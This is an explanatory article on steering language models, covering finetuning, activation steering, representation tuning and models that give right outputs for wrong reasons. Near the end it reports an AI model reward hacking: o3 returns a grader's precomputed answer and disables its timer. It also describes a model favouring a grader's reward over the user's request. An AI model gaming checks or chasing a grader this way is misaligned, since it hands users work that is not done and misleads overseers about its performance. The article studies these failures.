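# Steering language models through their outputs or their internal representations, and how finetuning can give right outputs for wrong reasons

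## Background: how a language model computes and how it is finetuned

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants and software agents run on such models. A new model makes a poor assistant, so developers steer it by changing it until its answers have the qualities they want, such as being helpful, honest or safe. Usually they show the model good outputs, or reward it for producing them, and adjust the network until such outputs become likely. Newer methods change the numbers that the network computes on its way to an output. Comparing the two approaches requires a rough understanding of what those numbers are and how training affects them.

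### From tokens to probabilities

Text enters the model as tokens, which are usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table, called the embedding matrix, to get a list of numbers, called a vector. In Meta's Llama 3, this vector has 4,096 entries.

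Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for the token at hand it computes a weight for every earlier token, then collects information from them in those proportions. The feedforward block works on each token's vector separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a bank of pattern detectors, each with a stored vector that it contributes when its pattern turns up. Neither part replaces the vector it started from. Each adds its result to it:

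h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are what attention and the feedforward block contribute at that layer.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer subtracts it. The vector that a layer computes for a given token is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, so a single token produces about 131,000 numbers even counting only the state after each layer.

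The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input. The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

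The prediction takes shape well before the last layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a translator for each layer, a simple map from that layer's vectors into the format of the final one, and checked how often the translator's top guess matched the model's final top token. Across eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, the match rate rose from about 20% to 35% of positions over roughly the first fifth of the layers. Some of these early matches probably need little computation, since "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. Still, in the two 32-billion-parameter models for which they plot the comparison, applying the unembedding directly to the same vectors recovered almost nothing until the last layers. Activations can therefore hold information about an answer in a form that the model's output step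 cannot yet decode.

The weights are the entries of the embedding, attention, feedforward and unembedding matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every prompt. Activations are temporary values that the model computes anew each time it runs on an input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting a model by what they change. Finetuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering, in the paper's narrower sense, changes the activations directly, for instance by adding a steering vector to them mid-run.

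### How finetuning changes the weights

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a body of text, which Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An algorithm computes the gradient, which is how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would change the loss. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to talk to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Finetuning is further training of such a model.

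In supervised finetuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and keep the next-token loss, but count only the response:

loss = − Σ log π(next response token | prompt, response so far)

The symbol π stands for the model as a function that assigns probabilities to responses. In supervised finetuning, the loss depends on the reference text and the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, not on the writer's reasons for choosing them. The gradient is used to change the weights so that each of those tokens becomes more probable after the ones before it. These changes are also small. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model, the peak learning rate (step size) in supervised finetuning was thirty times smaller than in the original training.

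Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and scores them. Where quality is a matter of judgement, the score comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second language model, one that outputs a single number r, so that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between scores counts, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. During reinforcement learning the reward model reads the prompt and the finished response and returns one number for the lot. The gradient then makes every token of a better-than-average response more likely, including tokens that had nothing to do with its quality, and every token of a worse one less likely. Over many samples the accidents tend to average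 out.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a simpler method for mathematics and code, where an automatic checker can replace the reward model. For code, the checker runs tests. Lambert gives a mathematical example in which the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The checker extracts the final answer from the response, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. A response that makes mistakes in the addition but reaches 77 by luck still earns the full reward.

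These methods also need outputs that vary in quality. If the model solves a problem on every attempt, all its attempts score the same and the reward supplies no gradient, whatever process produced the answers. Many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

Chasing reward alone can wreck a model. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model that optimises it too hard starts repeating itself, switching languages or writing nonsense. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π₀:

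maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The objective is to maximise the average reward for the model's responses to training prompts, minus a penalty of β times the distance the model has drifted from the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance as the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the new model's own responses. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and grows large when the new model often produces text that was very unlikely under the original.

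This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal finetuned model is the starting model with its responses reweighted by reward. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. Both terms of the objective concern responses and their probabilities. The penalty keeps the model's text close to what the starting model would have written, but does not penalize changes in the activations that produce the text. Many recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are trained without this penalty. Lambert lists Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero as examples, and says developers removed it partly because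 automatic checkers are harder to exploit than reward models.

Preference optimisation pursues the same objective without a reward model and without sampling. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the trick is to run the exact solution backwards. If the reward determines the best model, then a model also implies a reward, namely β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this into the formula for human preferences gives a loss that developers can compute straight from the comparison data:

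loss = − log σ( β · log[ π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β · log[ π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ] )

with y₁ the response people preferred. The signal here is a pair of finished texts and a label for the better one. The gradient changes the weights so that y₁ gains probability relative to y₂, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Developers now chain these methods into long sequences. Several 2026 recipes end with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes text and learns to match the token probabilities that specialist teacher models assign to it. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. A teacher's probabilities for each token carry far more information than a single number per response, but they are still information about outputs. In all of these methods, the gradient may alter weights anywhere in the network or, with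 low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which requires less memory, only in a small set of added matrices. The activations change as a result, but no term in the loss specifies what they should be.

### Concepts as directions

Most attempts to interpret a model's activation vectors start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes many concepts approximately as directions in the space of its activations. Under this hypothesis, moving a vector along a concept's direction makes that concept more pronounced. The way a model encodes a concept is called its representation of that concept. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than transformers. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding the result to "France" gave a vector close to "Paris", as if the difference were a direction for "capital of".

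Ferrando and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Tigges and colleagues found a direction for sentiment in a language model and subtracted multiples of it from the residual stream. The model then wrote text of the opposite sentiment. This is stronger evidence than word arithmetic because the intervention changed what the model did, though sentiment is a very simple concept.

The hypothesis does not cover everything. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, treat it as an assumption and give curved surfaces as the alternative. Lombardo and colleagues cite work in which transformers build and manipulate such surfaces inside the residual stream. If a model represented a quantity as positions around a circle, no single direction would correspond to more of it. Ostermann and colleagues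 make the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough to be useful, which seems to be about as much as the evidence supports.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the model, records the activations at some layer, trains the classifier to separate them, and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier is linear, the direction perpendicular to its dividing plane is a candidate for the direction that represents sentiment. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe may also have learned the task by itself, so careful researchers train another probe on scrambled labels and compare the two.

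A probe needs someone to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not, and they address a further difficulty. Models seem to encode more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, a condition known as superposition, so the directions overlap and single entries of the vector respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

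activation = Σ (strength of feature i) · (direction of feature i) + error

A sparse autoencoder's loss penalises its reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, which keeps most features at zero for any given input. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. The reconstruction error is a weakness because the model may be using information that the autoencoder leaves out. Ferrando and colleagues cite estimates that this error accounts for 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a finding that it disturbs the model's predictions much more than random noise does.

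Suppose developers finetune two copies of a model, and both give the same good answers, with the same probabilities, to every training prompt. Both copies therefore score the same on every loss and reward described above. Yet one copy's answers may depend on what the developers cared about, while the other's depend on something that happened to accompany it in the training data, or on a flaw in the checker (exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking). Does this difference matter if both models give the same good answers?

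## Steering by outputs and steering by internal representations

If two copies of a model give identical answers, a training signal can tell them apart only by using something besides their outputs, most obviously their activations.

Behaviour-level steering trains a model with a signal computed only from its outputs. These include its token probabilities as well as the text it writes, so supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning, preference optimisation and distillation from a teacher's probabilities are all behaviour-level. Developers choose which outputs they want, and the gradient determines how the activations change.

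Representation-level steering changes a model by editing its activations. The developers choose a layer and some token positions, and replace the activation h at each position with a new vector F(h). The later layers then compute the output from the edited vector. The developers control the activations directly and find out afterwards how the edit affects the text.

### Where, what and when

The two definitions answer different questions, though they look like opposites. Steering methods can differ in where developers measure the signal that determines a change, what they change, and when they change it. People often treat these as a single question, probably because the best-known methods differ on all three. Finetuning measures outputs and changes weights before release, while activation steering reads activations and changes activations during use, but other combinations exist.

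| Method | Where the signal comes from | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | Outputs | Weights | In training |
| Contrastive activation addition | Activations | Activations | In use |
| Steering vector optimised on outputs | Outputs | Activations | Vector learned in training, added in use |
| Representation tuning | Activations, usually with a lighter loss on outputs | Weights | In training |

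Contrastive activation addition uses no loss or gradient, so "signal" in its row means the recorded activations developers use to calculate the vector.

The last two rows are mixed cases. A steering vector optimised on outputs edits activations, so it is representation-level by the definition above. But developers find it with the same kind of loss as in supervised finetuning, so two vectors that produce the same probabilities in different ways get the same loss. Representation tuning changes the weights permanently, as ordinary finetuning does, but its loss is computed from activations, so two models with identical outputs can get different losses. For the problem of the two copies, then, whether the training signal comes from outputs or activations matters more than whether developers edit weights or activations.

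The distinction between changing weights and changing activations is not sharp. Wehner and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector to the output of a feedforward block is the same as adding it to the block's bias term, which is a weight. They still classify methods by whether a method changes activations or weights, and separately by how developers find the direction. Developers can find it by reading activations on chosen inputs, optimising for outputs, or learning a dictionary of features without labels.

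### Activation addition and its contrastive version

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs only two prompts. To make a model's text more loving, they take the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and pad the shorter one if the two differ in their number of tokens. They run each through the model, record the residual stream at a chosen layer ℓ, and subtract:

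v = h₊(ℓ) − h₋(ℓ)

Next they run the user's prompt as far as layer ℓ, add a multiple of v at a chosen position, and let the rest of the model run:

h(ℓ) → h(ℓ) + c · v

The injection coefficient c sets the strength and is typically below 15. The model's weights don't change. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The choice of layer matters a good deal. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector.

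A single pair is a shaky basis for a vector. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, in how common they are and in which words tend to follow them, and all of that ends up in v. Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs instead. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build each contrast pair from one multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and one letter means yes and the other no. Only the letter differs within a pair, so they record the activation at the letter and average the differences:

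v = (1/N) Σ [ h(questionᵢ, letter showing the trait) − h(questionᵢ, other letter) ]

Over hundreds of pairs, accidental differences tend to cancel unless they always go the same way. If (A) always marked the trait, v would include the difference between the letters A and B, so Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order. This matters because in Llama 2 the activations always separated by letter, but began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers.

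To steer the model, Panickssery and colleagues added a multiple of v at every token position after the user's prompt. They tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter chat model and found the largest effects around layer 13. When they added a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the model called eating only dessert a great idea, and when they subtracted it, the model warned about sugar, fat and calories. Large multipliers made the text worse, so the researchers limited their size.

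The arithmetic is easy to follow with activations of three numbers instead of thousands. Suppose two contrast pairs give these activations:

| | With the trait | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, 2) |

The mean difference is v = (2, 0, 1). If a new prompt produces the activation (0, 3, 1), adding the vector with a multiplier of 0.5 gives

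(0, 3, 1) + 0.5 · (2, 0, 1) = (1, 3, 1.5)

The second entry stays at 3 because neither pair differed there. The third entry rises even though only the second pair differed there. That difference may come from the trait or from something incidental to that one question, and we can't tell which by averaging only two pairs.

Developers can also remove a trait's direction from an activation altogether. They calculate how much of v the activation a contains and subtract exactly that much:

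a → a − [ (a · v) / (v · v) ] · v

Here a · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a = (0, 3, 1) this gives 1, and v · v is 5, so the new activation is (0, 3, 1) − 0.2 · (2, 0, 1) = (−0.4, 3, 0.8). Its product with v is zero. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removal subtracts more from activations that lie further along v.

Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that adding the mean difference brings the activations without the trait closer to their partners with it, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. In the example, adding the mean difference leaves each activation at a squared distance of 1 from its partner. Adding the first pair's difference, (2, 0, 0), would instead give squared distances of 0 for the first pair and 4 for the second, an average of 2.

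A common alternative is to use the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction in which they vary most. In the example, the two differences share their first entry and vary only in the third, so this method returns (0, 0, 1) and misses what both pairs have in common. Im and Li find the same problem in real data, where the positive and negative activations sometimes differ in a direction almost perpendicular to the principal component. Their theorem only concerns average distances between activations, so it does not guarantee that the steered model writes better text, and steering may work badly on some prompts.

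Panickssery and colleagues also finetuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model on the same multiple-choice questions they used for the steering vector. Finetuning changed the model's weights until it was likely to produce the target answer letter. To calculate the steering vector, they instead included both letters in the input and measured the difference the letters made to the model's activations. Calculating the vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while finetuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

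### Edits learned from outputs

A steering vector can also come from gradient descent. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) freeze the model, add αv to the hidden state at one layer, and train both the direction v and the strength α with the supervised finetuning loss. The gradient passes through the frozen layers without changing them. Earlier methods trained only v and chose α afterwards, which required sampling hundreds of steered responses for each new vector.

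Training α and v together is delicate because the model receives only their product. If α is large, a small step in v changes the activations a lot. Bao and colleagues work out how the step sizes should scale as models get wider, and conclude that the product of the two learning rates should stay constant. They also steer only a few prompt tokens and no generated tokens, because steering every token can damage the text whatever the strength.

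The loss can also come from preference data. Wehner and colleagues describe BiPO, a method that optimises a vector so that adding it makes preferred responses more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely.

A fixed vector pushes every activation the same way. Representation finetuning learns an edit that depends on the activation it receives. The main version in Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, is

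h → h + Rᵀ( Wh + b − Rh )

The matrix R has a small number r of perpendicular rows, each of length one. Rh gives r coordinates of the activation h, and Wh + b gives their new values. Rᵀ converts the difference into a change to the full vector. The components of h perpendicular to the rows of R do not change. Training fits R, W and b without changing the model's own weights.

If r = 1, R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 0.5, 0) and b = 0.5, the edit sets the first entry to half the second entry plus 0.5. It turns (0, 3, 1) into (2, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1). A single steering vector could not make both changes, because it would add the same amount to the first entry each time.

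The formula comes from an interpretability experiment in which researchers run a model on one input, copy part of an activation from a second input into it, and check whether the output changes as it should if that part carries a given concept. *ReFT* replaces the copied value with a learned one. It is trained with the same signal as supervised finetuning, the next-token loss on reference responses, and nothing in training requires the r coordinates to correspond to any concept a person could name. But it can change much less, because it trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA and applies the edit only at a few positions near the start and end of the prompt. Wehner and colleagues place such methods on a spectrum between representation engineering and ordinary finetuning, which seems right.

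### Sparse-autoencoder features

The features of a sparse autoencoder can also serve as steering directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when this feature was turned up, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

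To steer with a feature, one holds its strength at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the procedure. They encode the activation x into feature strengths z, decode it again, and store the reconstruction error. Then they set the strength of the chosen feature f to α, decode the edited strengths, and add the error back. Because decoding is linear, almost everything cancels, and what remains is

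x → x + (α − z_f) · d_f

where d_f is the direction of the feature. So this is activation addition too, with an amount that depends on how active the feature already is. With α = 10, an activation in which the feature has strength 3 moves by 7 · d_f, and one in which it already has strength 10 does not move at all.

Adding the error back is important because the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and passing on only the rebuilt version would lose much of it. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses a simpler form, x → x + α · d_f, which needs no encoding during use but adds the same amount whether or not the feature is already active.

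In the terms of the table above, the signal behind these directions comes from activations, since the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them. The autoencoder isn't trained to find any particular trait, so someone still has to pick the right feature out of millions, and the dictionary may not contain it.

### Representation tuning

Steering with a vector requires adding it every time the model runs. Representation tuning avoids this by training the weights so that the model produces the desired activations by itself. Wehner and colleagues describe an early version from 2023 that trains a LoRA adapter to match the activations a steering vector would produce.

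Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, tried this for honesty on Llama-2-13b-chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. The contrast pairs were true-or-false questions. One side of each pair had an instruction to be honest and the correct answer, the other an instruction to be dishonest and a wrong answer. Ackerman took the mean difference in activations, scaled it to length one, and finetuned the model to align its activations at layers 11 to 17 with it. The loss for one activation was

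0.5 · ( 1 − cos(h, v) ) / 2

The cosine is 1 when h and v point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss runs from 0 to 0.5. Ackerman also used a standard token loss with a lower weight, which kept the text coherent. For comparison, Ackerman finetuned a second copy of the model to give the correct letter, using the token loss alone, and steered a third copy with the vector during use.

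Both kinds of finetuning scored close to the maximum on simple facts like those in training, but they differed on open-ended tests. These tests consisted of 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, such as playing a travel agent who earns commission on a dirty resort. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which of two responses was more honest, and saw each pair in both orders. On the 21 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the representation-tuned model in 76% of cases and the original model in 10%, with ties for the rest (p = 0.002). For the model trained on tokens alone, the figures were 38% and 14%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.21). On the ambiguous questions, they were 60% and 15% for representation tuning (p = 0.04), and 30% and 35% for token training.

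This is the most useful comparison because the training data were similar and the signal came from activations in one case and outputs in the other. Training on activations worked better, but the experiment was small and used an old model, with 41 open-ended prompts and two language models as judges. Ackerman also used instructions to be honest or dishonest to calculate the vector but left them out of the finetuning data, so the vector contained information about honesty that the token-trained model never received. That could explain some of the gap, regardless of where the loss was measured. The two models also differed in which weights were trained, since representation tuning changed only two sets of attention matrices per layer and token training changed all the matrices in those layers.

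Representation tuning's advantage over ordinary steering is less clear. In a direct comparison on all 41 prompts, the honesty-tuned model beat the steered one about twice as often as it lost, but the difference was not statistically significant. When both models were pushed toward dishonesty, the judges rated the steered model more honest slightly more often than the tuned one, but this difference was not significant either. Representation tuning barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, although Ackerman had the impression that the tuned models were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

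### Prompting, finetuning and steering compared

Ostermann and colleagues compare these approaches on eight criteria. A reliable method produces stable behaviour across repeated trials and similar inputs, and one that generalises carries its change over to settings absent from training. A specific method leaves unrelated behaviour alone, a composable one combines with other changes without harm, and a reversible one is easy to undo. The other criteria are ease of use, computation needed and data needed. Each approach gets a plus on a criterion if studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus if they systematically report its absence or heavy resource use, and a zero if the evidence is mixed, there is too little research, or results depend heavily on the task.

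| Criterion | Prompting | Full finetuning | LoRA | Mean-difference vectors | Learned activation edits | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
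| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

Steering looks best on specificity and reversibility, where all three versions get a plus. Full finetuning gets a minus on both, because it changes behaviour globally and can make a model forget other skills. Prompting is easy and takes few resources, but small changes in wording can change the result.

Several of the zeros reflect disagreement between studies. Mean-difference vectors often transfer to new prompts but sometimes fail when the wording changes, depending on the concept. Autoencoder features get a zero for reliability because they helped in some tasks but did worse than simpler methods on a prominent benchmark, a result that Jørgensen and Hansen now partly dispute. All three kinds of steering get a zero for composability. Developers can add several vectors together, but vectors that are not perpendicular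 interfere with one another, and hardly anyone has tested combinations of learned edits. Learned edits get zeros for data and training only because they need about as much of both as other efficient forms of finetuning.

Some of the firmer ratings also deserve caution. LoRA gets a plus for composability, although according to the same paper, combining several LoRA modules cleanly remains difficult. Full finetuning gets a minus for reversibility on the ground that undoing it requires retraining, but developers who kept the original weights can reload them, though they can't easily undo one learned change and keep the others. The plus for finetuning's generalisation is based on transfer within the training distribution and to similar domains, where a wrong internal process is least likely to show.

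Ostermann and colleagues ran no new experiments and call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, and treat the mechanism as secondary. None of their eight criteria measures which internal process produces the new behaviour.

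## What it means to give the right output for the wrong reason

Two copies of a model can give the same answers for different reasons. A model's reason for an output is whatever the output depends on, whether or not the model deliberates. Researchers can find it by changing something and checking whether the output changes. An output is right for the wrong reason when it matches the intended output on the inputs tried so far but depends on a proxy, which is something that agrees with the intended goal on those inputs but can differ from it on others.

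*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) contains a toy example. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that aims for as many button presses as possible will behave exactly like one that aims for as much light as possible. Cutting the wire between the button and the lamp would reveal the difference, because only the system that aims for presses would still have a reason to press the button.

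A good test separates the proxy from the intended goal by changing one without the other. The output should change when the tester changes what ought to matter and holds the proxy fixed, but not when the tester changes only the proxy. Reasons can be mixed, since an output may depend on both, and they are wrong only relative to what the developers wanted.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which it starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to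 move right, which was a proxy for the intended goal of reaching the coin.

When the coin is moved, an agent that had learned "move right" would produce much the same runs as one that had learned "go to the end wall". To tell the two proxies apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" is the better description. The critic, another part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned a different proxy. It gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

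The score alone can hide this failure. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a program that chose at random among rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%, presumably because anything moving right will reach many of the coins.

The agent could also learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

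### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) finetuned a photograph classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The training images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured the chance that the classifier ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

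The proxy was the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone scores 0.861 on the combined test set. The hospital was also easy to identify from the images, since a separate network did so correctly for more than 99.9% of those from these two hospitals. That network detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

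The drop in Indiana is limited evidence because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the patients there differed in other ways too. A second experiment was better controlled. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. A stronger link between hospital and disease raised the classifier's score on new images from those hospitals but lowered it in Indiana. With pneumonia in 5% of patients at each hospital, the scores were 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, they were 0.899 and 0.641.

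This is also a case of mixed reasons. The proxy doesn't help within a single hospital, yet the original classifier still scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's. It had probably learned something about lungs, although finer proxies may have contributed, since pneumonia rates also differed between departments at Mount Sinai. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later found the same weakness in COVID-19 classifiers, which lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems.

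### Sentences that share their words

The third case is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes these two methods by swapping the roles. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains all the words of "The actor paid the judge" but does not imply it.

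A model can learn to rely on word overlap because it usually gives the right answer. In MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that break it. They trained four models on this set, including a finetuned version of BERT, an early language model. All four scored well on MNLI's own test questions, and BERT got 84% of them right.

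The researchers then generated 30,000 new pairs to test the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. On the half where the rules give the right answer, the models were almost always correct. On the other half, most scores were below 10%. Models that were merely confused would have scored about 50%, but these nearly always gave the wrong answer that the overlap rule predicts. Crowdworkers who took the same test averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves.

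BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". It probably had the information it needed, since earlier work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in their test to the training data, the models generally did very well on new pairs of the same types. Some of the improvement may have come from new proxies. When the researchers left out the passive sentences that imply their partner but kept many that don't, BERT got every example of the missing type wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive sentence never implies its partner.

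### Related failures

Reward hacking differs from this problem because the output itself is bad. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The code o3 wrote looked up the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a mechanism the grader needed to measure the running time. o3 had not misunderstood the task. When METR asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Anyone who reads the code can see that it does not do the job, and a better grader would reject it. A right output for the wrong reason would pass even a perfect grader, because there is nothing wrong with the output.

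Some writers use "reward hacking" more broadly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) counts the pneumonia classifier as a reward hacker, arguing that reward hacking can occur wherever one measure stands in for another. This blurs a useful distinction, because the classifier scored well by ranking the images correctly, without exploiting a fault in the scoring.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system that did well in training remains competent on new inputs but pursues something other than the intended goal. The coin agent is the standard example. Langosco and colleagues point out that a reward hacker scores highly on the reward it was given, whereas a misgeneralising agent scores badly on it. Goal misgeneralisation implies that the system produced its earlier, successful outputs for the wrong reason, because it was already relying on a proxy. But a model can rely on a proxy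 for years without misgeneralising, if it never receives an input that exposes the proxy. The term also fits the pneumonia classifier poorly, because it is odd to say that a classifier has a goal.

Agents can learn consistent goals that nobody chose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then put each agent in new mazes with two objects. In most of these pairs, neither object was one the agent had been trained to reach, so there was no correct choice. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The result therefore concerns the consistency of the agents' goals more than errors in them.

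Reward-seeking means letting behaviour depend on beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a version of o3 without safety training. A user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata after the request described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model gave an even number. When the grader rewards what the user asked for, the same disposition produces the right output. Reward-seeking still always involves a wrong reason, at least if the developers want the model to do what people ask because they asked for it.

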